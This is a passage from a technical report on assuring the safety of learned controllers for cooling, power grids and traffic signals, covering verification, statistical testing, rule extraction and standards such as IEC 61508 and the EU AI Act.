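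*Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) used reachability to prove two notional, open-source systems safe. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analyzed the original test case by working backwards from collisions to see whether any earlier state could lead to one. Most earlier work had checked only the networks' outputs. Bak and Tran found the prototype unsafe even when they assumed perfect sensors, an aircraft that follows advice instantly and an intruder that flies straight. Their finding is stronger because they made such favorable assumptions, which would have weakened a proof of safety.

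### Worst cases on the power grid

Test results and proven bounds can differ widely for networks that approximate optimal power flow. *Learning Optimal Power Flow* (Venzke, Qu and colleagues, 2020) gave the first worst-case guarantees for such networks, on grids of up to 300 buses. The proven worst-case violations were up to ten times larger than those that conventional methods found. They occurred at the edge of the training range, so training on a wider range of demand than the network will handle in service reduces them.

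Giraud and colleagues went further and used the bounds during training. Besides penalizing violations in the training examples, they penalized the worst violation that CROWN could not rule out. They tried this on grids of 57 to 793 buses, with each load between 60 and 100% of its nominal value. On the largest grid, the worst violations of generator and voltage limits were:

| | Ordinary training, worst in 5,000 tests | Ordinary training, proven bound | Bounds used in training, worst in 5,000 tests | Bounds used in training, proven bound |
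|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generator output | 0.75 | 3,820 | 0.76 | 4.66 |
| Voltage | 0.01 | 53 | 0.05 | 0.35 |

Engineers usually express power on these test grids in units of 100 MW, and voltage as a fraction of its nominal value. The bound of 3,820 therefore equals 382,000 MW, about 29 times the grid's nominal load, so it mainly reflects the looseness of the calculation. With the new training, the true worst overshoot is between 76 and 466 MW, and the worst voltage violation is between 5 and 35% of nominal. These ranges are a large improvement but still far too wide for an operator to rely on. Although software can clamp a generator's setpoint to its limit, with another generator making up the difference, it cannot clamp a voltage elsewhere on the grid in the same way.

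The competition's power-flow questions are narrower. They cover changes around load profiles with a known solution and test only whether violations stay within a tolerance, which helps explain why 68 of the 69 were solved.

Another weakness of the proofs on the 793-bus grid is that the line flows they cover would differ somewhat from those on a real grid. Giraud and colleagues had the network predict the voltage at every bus, because fixed formulas then give every line flow and the verifier can bound them. But the predicted voltages do not quite match the demand, which a real grid has to serve. On the largest grid, the match at individual loads was 89.5% with ordinary training and 84.9% with the new method. A network that predicts only generator settings avoids the mismatch, because a power-flow program calculates the rest, but the verifier cannot carry bounds through that program's repeated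 approximations.

### How many clean trials are enough

Statistical evidence does not require access to the network's weights. If each trial fails independently with probability *p*, the chance that *n* trials all succeed is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. After *n* clean trials, an engineer can reject, at 95% confidence, any *p* that would have made such a record less than 5% likely. The largest *p* that remains satisfies

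$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

Three hundred trials without a failure are therefore still consistent with a failure rate of 1%. The same rule produced the earlier figure for offline learning in server rooms, where 2,000 hours without a breach were consistent with a rate of one breach per 670 hours.

The rule requires very long tests for rare failures. To show that a controller fails dangerously no more than once in 10 million hours, an owner would need 30 million hours without a dangerous failure, or about 3,400 years at one plant. A thousand plants could collect those hours in 3.4 years, but a single failure in that time would raise the 3 in the formula to about 4.7 and lengthen the test by more than half.

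The trials must also be independent and typical of the conditions in service. A controller may make hundreds of decisions on one mild day, but these amount to little more than a single trial. Simulation can easily supply millions of hours of operation, but those hours only show how the controller behaves in the simulator. If the simulator never includes a stuck valve, more runs will not show what the controller does when a valve sticks.

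### Deploy, abstain or no-go

Waiting for random trials to fail is wasteful when most of them are easy. Jang, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *DEPLOY-RL*, instead search for the boundary between conditions that a policy can handle and conditions that it cannot. Each simulated run has stress settings, such as sensor noise and delay, and receives a score that falls with broken limits, bad worst cases and slow recovery. A score below 0.8 counts as a failure. A statistical model predicts the score μ for settings not yet tried, with an uncertainty σ, and the software next tests the settings with the highest value of

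$$-|\mu-0.8|+\beta\sigma+\gamma w$$

where *w* measures how common those settings will be in service. Take β = 2 and γ = 0.5, and leave out some rescaling. Common settings (*w* = 1) with a predicted score of 0.95 and an uncertainty of 0.02 get 0.39. Equally common settings near the boundary, at 0.81 with an uncertainty of 0.05, get 0.59, so the software tests them first. If those boundary settings were rare (*w* = 0.2), they would get only 0.19. The search therefore gives priority to common failures over rare ones, which suits a limit on how often failures happen but could miss a rare disaster.

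A small network turns the search results into a risk score *r* between 0 and 1. The researchers then calibrate that score on 500 other policies, whose true failure rates they measure in fresh simulations. A policy counts as unsafe if it fails in more than 5% of scenarios. The calibration error is 1 − *r* for an unsafe policy and zero for any other. The safety margin *q* is the 451st smallest of the 500 errors, a method known as conformal calibration. The verdict is

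- *deploy* if *r* + *q* is at most 0.05;
- *no-go* if *r* alone is above 0.05;
- *abstain* otherwise, in which case a PID or MPC controller runs the plant.

With a margin of 0.02, for example, policies with risk scores of 0.01, 0.08 and 0.04 would get these three verdicts in turn.

The method guarantees that the chance of a policy being both unsafe and deployed is at most 10%. The share of deployed policies that are unsafe can be higher. If a procedure approved 40% of candidates, for example, a quarter of those approved could be unsafe. If only 8% of candidates were unsafe, a procedure that approved every one would also meet the guarantee. The guarantee also depends on the new policy resembling a random draw from the same pool as the 500. Developers usually submit the best of many attempts, and Jang and colleagues acknowledge that such selection breaks this assumption.

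In simulations of a paper machine and a standard chemical-plant benchmark, the results were better than the guarantee. Of the deployed policies, 4.4% were unsafe, compared with 8.6% for the best competing method. The method reached a definite verdict on 88.6% of policies, and its search needed about 152 runs per policy, compared with 320 for that competitor.

All of this depends on the mix of conditions the owner specifies in advance, here 70% normal and 30% stressed. When the actual mix differed from the specified one by 30%, the share of deployed policies that were unsafe rose to 19.4%. Regular recalibration reduced it to 9.2%. Even a correctly approved policy may fail in one scenario out of 20. Approval could therefore justify starting a supervised trial with a fallback, but not removing the fallback. Jang and colleagues recommend first running an approved policy in shadow mode, where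 it calculates commands without controlling anything.

### Proofs for fixed rules, and AI that writes them

An engineer could replace the two-neuron network with a written rule that lowers the setpoint by as much as the room is too warm, up to 1°C. The rule and the network give the same output for every input, so the rule also loses control of the room when outside heat adds 0.6°C per step. A safety proof for a fixed rule needs a plant model too. Even the short proof that integral action removes a steady error assumes that the loop settles, which depends on the plant. But with a written rule, an engineer can often do the proof by hand and see which facts about the plant it uses. Small decision trees that imitate a network keep part of this advantage.

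Fixed rules also benefit from automatic checks. A reachability analysis of the condenser-water routine in Guideline 36 would probably have found the state in which its setpoint stuck, if the plant model allowed sudden jumps in load.

Researchers have begun to put control theory into Lean, a programming language in which a small trusted program checks every step of a proof. *Foundations of Machine-Checked Control Theory in Lean* (Doll and Shames, 2026) presents a library that includes Lyapunov's stability theory and the small-gain theorem. In the simplest form of that theorem, a feedback loop of two stable parts is stable if the product of their gains is below 1.

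AI can now write such proofs for particular controllers. In *LLM2Cert* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026), a language model proposed a Lyapunov or barrier function for each of 105 systems and, where needed, a control law. Automatic solvers then searched for counterexamples. If they could neither find one nor rule one out, the model wrote a Lean proof and used the error messages to repair it. The method verified 81 systems, compared with 63 when the model had only one attempt and no feedback.

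One of the systems has two state variables and two control signals:

$$x_1'=x_2+u_1,\qquad x_2'=-0.3x_1-0.2(1+\cos x_1)x_2-0.1x_1^3+u_2$$

It starts within 0.6 of the origin and must avoid a disc of radius 1 around the point (2, 2). The language model proposed the control law *u*ᵢ = −*x*ᵢ/(1 + *x*ᵢ²) and the barrier function *W* = 1 − *x*₁² − *x*₂², which is positive inside a circle of radius 1 and negative outside. The solvers confirmed that the controls stay within their limits, that every starting state is inside the circle, and that the whole disc is outside it. They ran out of time on the last condition, that *W* always rises on the circle itself, so that the state cannot cross it. The model's third attempt at a Lean proof succeeded. It rewrites the rate of change as

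$$W'=2\sum_{i=1}^{2}\frac{x_i^2}{1+x_i^2}\;-\;0.2\,(7-x_1^2)\,x_1x_2\;+\;0.4\,(1+\cos x_1)\,x_2^2$$

On the circle, the first term is at least 1, the second is at least −0.7, and the last is never negative. So *W* rises at a rate of at least 0.3.

The software fixes the statement to be proved in advance and rejects unfinished steps, so the language model cannot get a proof accepted by weakening the claim or leaving gaps. A person still has to check that the equations describe the real plant. In this example, an unmodeled force that changed the state at a rate of up to 0.15 in any direction could lower *W*′ by at most 0.3, so the state still could not leave the circle, but a stronger force could push it out.

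LLM2Cert writes its own control laws as short formulas and does not verify large trained networks. It searches for safety or stability, not low energy use. An owner with good equations for a plant could use such a method to get a readable fallback with a checked proof, and let a learned controller above it search for energy savings.

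## Turning what was learned into rules people can read

An owner can benefit from a learned controller without letting it run the plant. Engineers train the controller in a simulator or on records, then install a written rule or a table of settings based on what it learned. The rule can go through the same review as any other, but it has to be short enough to read and keep enough of the controller's benefit to be worth the effort.

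### Copying a network into a decision tree

Distillation trains a simple model to imitate a complicated one. To distill a policy into a decision tree, developers run the policy and record each state with the action it chose. A standard algorithm, CART, then looks for the test that best separates the actions. Suppose a network ran one chiller in 60 recorded hours and two in the other 40. A tree with no tests would always choose one chiller and be wrong for 40 hours. Testing whether the load exceeds 165 tons might put 55 one-chiller hours and 3 two-chiller hours below the threshold, and 5 and 37 above it, which leaves 8 errors. The algorithm then keeps splitting the groups until the tree reaches a size limit.

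A tree can score well on these records and still control the plant badly, because they contain only states that the network's own actions led to. One wrong answer can take the plant into a state the tree has never seen, where the tree is likely to err again. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, explain that a copy with error rate ε on the records can make up to *T*²ε mistakes over *T* steps. With an error rate of 0.1% and 288 decisions a day, that is up to 83 mistakes a day, compared with 0.3 if errors did not compound.

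Their remedy is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation:

1. Fit a first tree to the network's records.
2. Let the tree take control and record the states it reaches.
3. Ask the network what it would have done in each of those states.
4. Add the answers to the records, fit a new tree, and repeat.

The tree thus learns to recover from its own mistakes. If the network can recover from them quickly, the extra loss grows in proportion to *T* rather than *T*². The early trees control the system badly, so this training should be done in a simulator.

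DAgger treats every mistake as equally bad. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduced VIPER, which gives each state a weight:

$$w(s) = V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

*V*(*s*) is the network's estimate of the reward from state *s*, and *Q*(*s*,*a*) is its estimate if action *a* is taken first. The weight is therefore the estimated reward lost by taking the worst action. If the worst switching mistake loses 1 point on a quiet night and 500 when a line is overloaded, VIPER samples the overloaded state 500 times as often. More of the tree's questions then cover the states where a mistake loses the most reward. On the video game Pong, VIPER needed 769 nodes (questions and answers) for a perfect score, while DAgger needed 7,967.

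For a simplified Pong, VIPER produced a tree with 31 nodes that never lost in testing, but a solver found a starting position from which the paddle wavered and could miss the ball. The original network did not fail from that position, so copying it into a tree had introduced the fault. But the tree was small enough for the researchers to find the bad decision and fix it by adding one question at the top. The solver then proved in under five seconds that the repaired tree never loses.

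Other tasks need far larger trees. Bastani and colleagues extracted one for making a simulated two-legged robot run, which kept 96% of the network's reward but had 9,757 nodes. At ten seconds a node, a reviewer would need 27 hours to read it once. Software could still check such a tree, but a person would find it hardly more readable than the network.

Vos and Verwer (2023), in *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes*, found that small trees trained to imitate a network waste questions on states they never reach. Their method instead gives a solver a full model of the task, and the solver searches for the tree of a given size with the highest expected reward. In 8 of 13 small problems, trees with seven questions came close to the best possible policy. The method needs a complete list of states, which limits it to tasks such as equipment staging or a single traffic signal.

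### A readable policy for a small grid

In *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026) distilled a decision tree from a policy that reroutes power on a simulated 14-substation grid. They first trained a neural network to choose among 219 switching actions. They then let it run the grid and recorded only states in which at least one line was above 85% of its limit, to keep the tree's questions from covering quiet periods. For each state, they sampled three actions from the network's probabilities. They limited the tree to 100 possible answers and also trained a random forest, which combines 100 larger trees.

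They tested every controller on the same 100 new scenarios, each up to three weeks long:

| Controller | Nodes | Scenarios completed | Average survival, days |
|---|---|---|---|
| No action | – | 3 | 5.5 |
| Original network | – | 37 | 13.5 |
| Decision tree | 199 | 59 | 16.4 |
| Random forest | 190,628 | 59 | 16.4 |

The tree outlasted the network it copied, although it chose the network's most probable action in only 78% of test states. This is probably in part because the network was only partly trained and still picked actions at random according to its probabilities. If it gives the best action a probability of 60%, it does something else 40% of the time, while a tree always takes the same action in a given state. Making the network always take its most probable action would show how much of the improvement comes from removing this randomness. The result does not mean that distillation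 generally improves a policy.

An operator could learn a lot from this tree. The first split depends on which busbar a particular grid element is connected to. One branch near the top covers about 90% of the samples and leads to a single action, rearranging substation 8. Most of the smaller branches near the top lead to rearranging substation 3. Engineers could simulate both actions under many loads and outages before the tree controlled anything. They could also test an even shorter rule that used only these two actions.

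Reading the tree also reveals a weakness. It relies mostly on how the switches are set, whereas the network relied mostly on how heavily the lines were loaded. The tree may therefore give the same answer in two situations where the switch positions match but the power flows are very different. In one scenario that it completed, it briefly pushed a line above 120% of its limit. Dmitruka and Freivalds recommend separate safety checks and a fallback.

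The tree kept the grid running for 78% of the available time on average. Zetto and colleagues' best agent, which simulates switching sequences before it acts, did so for 98.4% of the time on a grid of the same size. An operator who can run those simulations has little reason to use the tree instead.

### Extracted rules for cooling

Several studies have found that short rules keep most of the energy savings of the controller they copy. In *Rule extraction from deep reinforcement learning controller and comparative analysis*, Razzano, Brandi and colleagues (2025) reduced a learned policy for a simulated office in Turin to 22 if-then rules. They also review earlier work, including a study of 27 rooms in which the original controller used model predictive control (MPC). In *Explainable RL and Rule Reduction for Better Building Control*, Cho and Park (2021) used a decision tree at most four questions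 deep for an office in South Korea.

| Test | Saving with original controller | Saving with extracted rules |
|---|---|---|
| Turin, one month, compared with Guideline 36 | 18% | 16% |
| South Korea, three days | 31.9% | 29.1% |
| 27 rooms, cooling season | 42% | 27% |
| 27 rooms, heating season | 18% | 33% |

The first two rows support the claim only weakly. Razzano and colleagues built and tested their rules on the same simulated July and assumed perfect weather forecasts. Replacing the network with rules also hurt comfort more than energy use. Their measure of temperature violations rose from 0.6 to 4.1, though it was 14.8 under Guideline 36. In South Korea, the existing controls never ran the building's heat pumps during the three test days, while both new controllers used them heavily. An engineer might have found much of that saving by checking why the heat pumps were off. In a simulated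 Chicago building, Guideline 36 already performed about as well as deep reinforcement learning, according to *Comparison study of high-performance rule-based HVAC control* (2022), so extracted rules could have added little there.

The Turin rules are easy to read, but the reasons behind them are not always clear. Seven of them set the temperature of the chilled water. When the supply air is below 13°C, the damper to the building's core is no more than 68% open, and the forecast for two hours ahead is at least 19°C, the setting depends on the forecast for four hours ahead. If that is above 23°C, the rules set the water to 12.5°C. Otherwise they set it to 11°C. The water is therefore warmer when the forecast is hotter, the opposite of what most engineers would expect. There may be a good reason for this, such as cooling the building early in the day, or the forecast may have coincided with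 something else in that one July, but a reader can't tell which from the rule. A forecast error of 0.1°C near the 23°C threshold could also change the water setpoint by 1.5°C.

Another of the seven rules, which sets the water to 14°C, was never used. Razzano and colleagues had fitted the trees only to states that the network visited, and the building never met that rule's conditions when the trees controlled it. DAgger corrects this kind of drift.

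Engineers can question a strange rule before they install it. *Go Beyond Black-box Policies* (2024) describes software that checks the paths in a decision tree for heating and cooling and corrects those that fail. Readable rules can also expose faults in the plant. Luo and colleagues' policy had learned to set one chiller 2°F warmer because its sensor read too high. In a tree, that would appear as an unexplained difference between chillers, and an engineer who investigated it could find the faulty sensor and correct both the sensor and the rule.

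### Signal plans that engineers approve

For traffic signals, the output of learning can be even simpler than a tree. Google's Green Light uses trips recorded by Google Maps to model traffic at a junction and infer when its lights change. It then recommends changes to the existing timing plan, such as moving a few seconds of green from one street to another or coordinating two neighboring signals. City engineers decide whether to apply them. *Project Green Light's work to reduce urban emissions using AI* (Matias, 2023) reports that applying them takes as little as five minutes. The junction needs no new equipment, and its controller still follows a fixed plan.

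Green Light covered 70 junctions in 12 cities in 2023. By May 2025 it had reached 18 cities on four continents and covered 114 junctions in Boston, according to Google's *Our project to reduce traffic emissions with AI has expanded* (2025). Google says Green Light could reduce stops by up to 30% and emissions at junctions by up to 10%. The first figure comes from Google's early comparisons of traffic before and after changes made in 2022 and 2023, and the second from a model that treats all traffic as one type of fuel-burning vehicle.

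Before-and-after comparisons can overstate the benefit of a program that picks congested junctions. Suppose a junction's average delay is normally 40 seconds, but nearby roadworks raise it to 50. If engineers retime the signal that month and the roadworks then end, delay falls by 20% even if the new timings have no effect. Comparing the junction with similar ones that engineers left alone would reveal the error.

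Boston hired the traffic analytics company INRIX to evaluate the second phase of its pilot. On average, delay fell by 13.5% and unnecessary stops fell by 20%, according to the City of Boston's *Mayor Wu Announces Expansion of Project Green Light Signal Optimization Program*. Boston also retimed 81 signals by traditional methods that fiscal year. Comparing those signals with the Green Light signals would show how much Green Light adds to ordinary maintenance.

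Henry Liu's team at the University of Michigan published a similar trial in *Nature Communications* in 2024. Using data from connected cars, it retimed signals in Birmingham, Michigan, and cut delay by up to 20% and stops by up to 30%. Liu attributes the size of the improvement to the town's old fixed timings, based on traffic counts that nobody had updated recently, in an interview for Scientific American's *Can Google Make Stoplights Smarter?*

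The same article shows why approval by engineers matters. Seattle reversed one of Green Light's changes because it brought no net benefit. Manchester's engineers often ignored the recommendations because they had timed signals to favor buses or keep through traffic out of residential streets. Green Light was minimizing stops for cars and could not account for those goals. A controller that set the signals directly would have undone those policies unless someone had first written them down as limits.

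A fixed signal plan does not adapt when traffic changes between retimings. Boston's staff typically make more than 1,000 real-time adjustments to signals each month, on top of the planned changes. Periodic retiming suits junctions where traffic is similar from week to week, but it does little for a street that fills with cars after an unscheduled road closure.

### Learning one number inside a formula

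A third option leaves the formula in charge and lets the network adjust a number in it while the signals run. Zhu and Tan (2026), in *Stability-Preserving Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneity-Aware Composite Max-Pressure Traffic Signal Control*, combine two versions of the max-pressure rule. One measures queues with roadside detectors, and the other measures how long connected vehicles have spent on each road. Each version scores every phase from 0 to 1, and the controller gives the green to the phase with the highest combined score:

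$$S(\phi) = (1-\alpha)\,Q(\phi) + \alpha\,T(\phi)$$

*Q* is the queue score and *T* is the travel-time score. Every 15 seconds, a network at each junction sets α, the weight on *T*, to 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, and *Q* gets the remaining weight, 1 − α. Suppose phases A, B and C have queue scores of 1, 0.6 and 0, and travel-time scores of 0, 0.7 and 1. Phase A has the highest weighted score if α is 0.25, B if it is 0.5, and C if it is 0.75.

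Retraining cannot change two properties of this design that a reviewer can rely on. If both formulas score one permitted phase below another, no weight can make the lower-scoring phase win. A separate rule limits how long any phase can stay red, and the tests set that limit at three minutes.

Zhu and Tan also prove that average queues stay finite whatever weights the network picks, as long as it does not use future information and demand is within what they call the strictly stabilizable region. This offers limited reassurance, because much the same argument would cover a controller that picked phases at random. The proof assumes that roads inside the road network hold a limited number of vehicles, so only queues waiting to enter can grow without limit. It also assumes that the rate at which those vehicles enter depends on current traffic, not on the phase being chosen. The choice of phase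 therefore changes the proof's inequality only by a bounded amount.

The theorem's result depends mostly on the condition on demand, which requires long waiting queues to tend to shrink in every permitted traffic state. They cannot shrink where a full road blocks the entrance, so the theorem gives little protection against gridlock. It also does not guarantee short delays or show that the network will learn good weights.

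The evidence for better performance comes from simulation. On a model of 45 junctions in Qinzhou, China, average delay was 193 seconds with the queue formula and 178 with the travel-time formula. The best fixed weight, 0.75, gave 175 seconds, and the learned weights gave 163. Adaptation accounted for about 12 of the 15 seconds gained over the better single formula, and a plan that engineers retuned once a year would have missed most of that. The policy also worked on a second city's network without retraining, where delay was only 2.4% higher than with a policy trained there.

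The learned weights follow a fairly simple pattern. The network gave more weight to travel times when more vehicles were connected, and more to queues when the roads were filling up. An engineer could write that pattern as a small table, with a weight for each combination of connected share and queue length, and test it on the same simulated streets. If the table kept most of the 12-second improvement, the city could install it instead of the network.

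## What standards, regulators and the law require

Owners who install a learned controller usually avoid having to certify it by keeping a conventional safety system beneath it and certifying that instead. Safety standards and the EU AI Act both allow for this arrangement, but they differ over when a controller is separate enough from the safety system to be exempt from the stricter requirements.

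### Integrity levels under IEC 61508

IEC 61508 is the general international standard for electronic systems that perform safety functions. A safety function brings equipment to a safe state, or keeps it there, when a particular hazard arises. One example is a trip that stops a compressor when its pressure gets too high.

Engineers first estimate how often the hazard would cause an accident without protection, then decide how rare the accident has to be. Suppose a vessel would burst once in 10 years without a trip, and the owner will tolerate one burst in 2,000 years. The trip may then fail at most once in every 200 times it is needed, which puts it at safety integrity level (SIL) 2:

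| Level | Chance of failing when needed, for demands up to once a year | Dangerous failures per hour, for more frequent demands |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

These rates work for relays and valves, which fail at random and whose failures can be measured statistically. A software bug is a design error, and finding one by testing alone could take millions of hours. The standard therefore prescribes development techniques, which become stricter as the level rises. The 2010 edition recommends tests that execute every program statement at SIL 1 and highly recommends them from SIL 2. It highly recommends tests of every branch from SIL 3. A developer who leaves out a highly recommended technique has to justify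 the omission.

The 2010 edition, which is still in force, barely mentions AI. It advises against using AI to correct faults at SIL 2 and above, but gives no method for approving a neural network that performs the safety function. Its prescribed techniques suit neural networks badly because they assume that engineers write code from a specification, whereas a network learns its behavior from data.

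A third edition of IEC 61508 is nearly finished. Voting on its first part closed on November 13, 2026 (IEC, 2026), and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* expects publication in early 2027. The new edition clarifies where AI falls within its scope but leaves most of the detail to other documents. *Understanding IEC 61508* (2025), a blog post by the engineering company Gofore, predicts that AI will be ready for safety-critical use around the time an app can reliably tell edible mushrooms from poisonous ones.

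### What TR 5469 allows

The third edition takes its categories from a technical report known as TR 5469, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024). The report offers guidance and sets no requirements. It sorts AI technology into three classes:

- *Class I*: developers can build and review it under existing safety standards.
- *Class II*: existing standards are not enough, but additional methods can close the gap.
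- *Class III*: no known methods can close the gap.

The class depends on the component. The code libraries that run a network can be Class I, while the trained network is more likely to be Class II or III. The full text, reprinted in Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), combines these classes with six usage levels:

| Usage level | What the AI does | Learning in service |
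|---|---|---|
| A1 | Makes automatic decisions inside the safety system | No |
| A2 | Works inside the safety system without making its decisions, for example in diagnostics | No |
| B1 | Helps develop a safety function that can decide automatically | No |
| B2 | Helps develop a safety function that cannot decide automatically | No |
| C | Stays outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly | No |
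| D | Stays outside and cannot affect it, because engineers have isolated it | Possible |

At level D, developers can use any class of AI under existing safety standards. At the other levels, Class II AI must meet additional requirements, and the report identifies no adequate methods for Class III.

Level C matters most for plant optimizers. The report's example is an AI technique that changes how often a safety system has to act. An optimizer that runs a plant closer to its trip fits that description even if it isn't connected to the trip. A strict reading of the table would then rule out daily retraining like that of Luo and colleagues' cooling policy, and would leave a Class III network with no accepted route to approval.

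*Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety*, from KAN, a German body that represents workplace safety interests in standards work, criticizes the scheme for ignoring the actual risk from the whole system. An AI function that trips a small pump and one that trips a large chemical reactor could both be rated A1 and Class II. Engineers still need the integrity levels to tell them apart.

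A successor series, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to supply the additional requirements for Class II. Its parts cover requirements, guidance and examples. BSI, the British standards body, put a draft third edition of IEC 61508 out for comment. The draft applies directly to Class I, but to Class II only in combination with TS 22440. The examples part of TS 22440 was still a draft when its comment period closed on April 10, 2026, according to ISO/IEC. Until the series is finished, a developer with a Class II network has to agree with the assessor on what evidence is suitable.

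### Aviation's proposals

Aviation regulators have written more about machine learning than most, but the detailed European rules are still proposals. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published the first proposal on November 10, 2025. It covers AI that assists people (Level 1) or works with them under their oversight (Level 2), according to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025). Bailey's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) reports that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply this framework to each branch of aviation. The second proposal is not among the recent work that EASA (2026) listed for a September conference of aviation authorities.

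In June 2026 the agency also released a draft of its third concept paper, which adds reinforcement learning and Level 3, where a person might not be present during the operation. Comments closed on August 12, according to EASA. Adding reinforcement learning does not by itself permit learning in flight, because developers can use it to train a policy and then freeze that policy.

The industry bodies SAE and EUROCAE have been working on a joint process standard, ARP6983/ED-324, for developing and certifying aviation products that contain AI. *Functional Safety and AI technologies* (Egawa and Mariani, 2022) lists it under its earlier name, AS6983. The committee planned to limit the first edition to supervised models trained before service, which would exclude reinforcement learning and adaptation in flight. An applicant with an adaptive controller would still have to negotiate with the regulator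 over what evidence to provide.

EASA's approach to software tools is useful to infrastructure owners. A tool may need no qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output, but it does need qualification if people rely on that output in safety-related work without checking it. By the same logic, a network that proposes a table of settings for engineers to test needs much less scrutiny than one that sends settings directly to the plant.

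### Which controllers the EU AI Act covers

The EU AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, which include AI used as a safety component in managing critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The Act covers only systems that infer how to produce their outputs, and its recitals exclude systems based on rules written entirely by people. A hand-written traffic-signal plan is therefore outside the Act, while a learned policy for the same junction may be high-risk. How the Act treats a decision tree distilled from a neural network is less clear, because a person can read its rules but did not write them.

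The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, defines a safety component as one that is meant to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, or whose failure would endanger them. AI used solely for performance optimization, efficiency, automation or convenience, with no safety role, qualifies only if its failure would endanger health and safety, so a vendor can't avoid the Act just by calling a product an optimizer.

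The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) apply the idea to particular systems. The guidelines are not binding, and the draft came out on May 19, before the amended definition became law. *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026), by the compliance vendor Secure Privacy, reports that the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year. *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), by the Irish law firm McCann FitzGerald, notes that the draft also requires a government to have designated the operator as a "critical entity" under a separate EU directive. The same software could therefore be high-risk at one utility and not at another.

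For a designated operator, the likely results are:

| System | Likely status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| AI that monitors traffic and adjusts the lights | High-risk | Example in the draft |
| Traffic analysis that does not itself change the signals | Not high-risk | Example in the draft |
| Demand forecasts for a grid with separate safety functions | Not high-risk | Example in the draft |
| Anomaly detection that supports decisions on grid stability or shutdown | High-risk | Example in the draft |
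| Learned voltage control on a grid | Uncertain | Failure could damage equipment, but the draft has no matching example |
| Energy optimizer for data center cooling | Probably not high-risk if independent protection works | Exclusion for optimizers |
| Chiller optimizer in an ordinary office | Not high-risk under the infrastructure list | The list does not include it |

AI can also be high-risk as part of a regulated product, such as certain machinery, so the last row does not settle every case.

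The draft applies the separation argument unevenly. It excludes a gas pipeline maintenance tool because the existing safety systems work independently of it, but includes AI that adjusts traffic lights, even though a conflict monitor catches conflicting greens whatever the AI does. However, the monitor doesn't prevent gridlock or blocked ambulances, which also worry the European Commission. The exclusion of grid imbalance forecasts is harder to defend. The draft excludes them for lacking a direct link to harm, but acknowledges that an error could mislead operators and affect grid stability. Under the amended definition, a regulator could reasonably ask whether such a failure endangers people or property.

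### Duties and dates

A company that supplies a high-risk system must manage the system's risks throughout its life, control the quality of its training data, document how it works and design it for human oversight. The system must record events automatically and meet standards for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. A utility that builds a controller for its own use takes on these duties itself. For AI on the infrastructure list, the supplier assesses its own compliance, without an outside certifier.

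Operators must monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. That is a short time for investigating a complicated failure, since the official inquiry into the Iberian blackout took most of a year. A supplier that learns of a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure must report it within two days.

The Act leaves more room for learning in service than TR 5469 does. A substantial modification requires a new assessment, but the definition in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, covers only changes not foreseen in the original assessment. A supplier could therefore plan for daily retraining, document the limits within which the network may change, and assess the system on that basis. The supplier would still need evidence that every network within those limits complies, which is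 much harder to produce than evidence for one frozen network.

The 2026 amendments took effect on July 27 and postponed the high-risk duties. According to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), these duties now apply to infrastructure systems from December 2, 2027 and to safety components of regulated products from August 2, 2028. McCann FitzGerald explains that infrastructure systems already in use before December 2027 are exempt unless their design changes significantly. Public authorities that use such systems have until August 2, 2030 to comply, so a city's learned signals would eventually come under the Act, while a private utility's older controller might not.

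### Guidance and audits in the United States

The United States has no equivalent law for AI in infrastructure. NERC's reliability standards are mandatory for the high-voltage grid, but they mainly regulate how operators run it. Operators must keep power flows and voltages within limits and staff control rooms with certified people, even when software chooses the settings. NERC's cybersecurity standards also require utilities to authorize and document software changes on important control systems. An auditor could treat a retrained neural network as such a change, which would make daily retraining laborious.

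In December 2025 the US cybersecurity agency CISA, with other American agencies and foreign partners, published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the computers that run physical equipment. The guidance advises owners to understand AI's risks, justify each use, set up governance and testing, and keep human oversight and a way to fail safely. It also warns against letting large language models make safety decisions. The guidance is voluntary and sets no acceptable failure rate, so an owner cannot use it to show a controller is safe enough.

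On September 17, 2026, New York's Public Service Commission ordered electric, gas and water utilities to list every use of AI in their operations within 60 days, according to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*. They must also disclose their policies and procedures, which the commission will compare with accepted governance frameworks. The commission's concerns include cyberattacks, configuration errors and "functional brittleness".

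The order's definition of AI covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives people have set. Read literally, this could include model predictive control and even some fixed rules. A broad inventory is useful because fixed rules also cause grid failures, but it could make a few important controllers hard to find among hundreds of routine programs.

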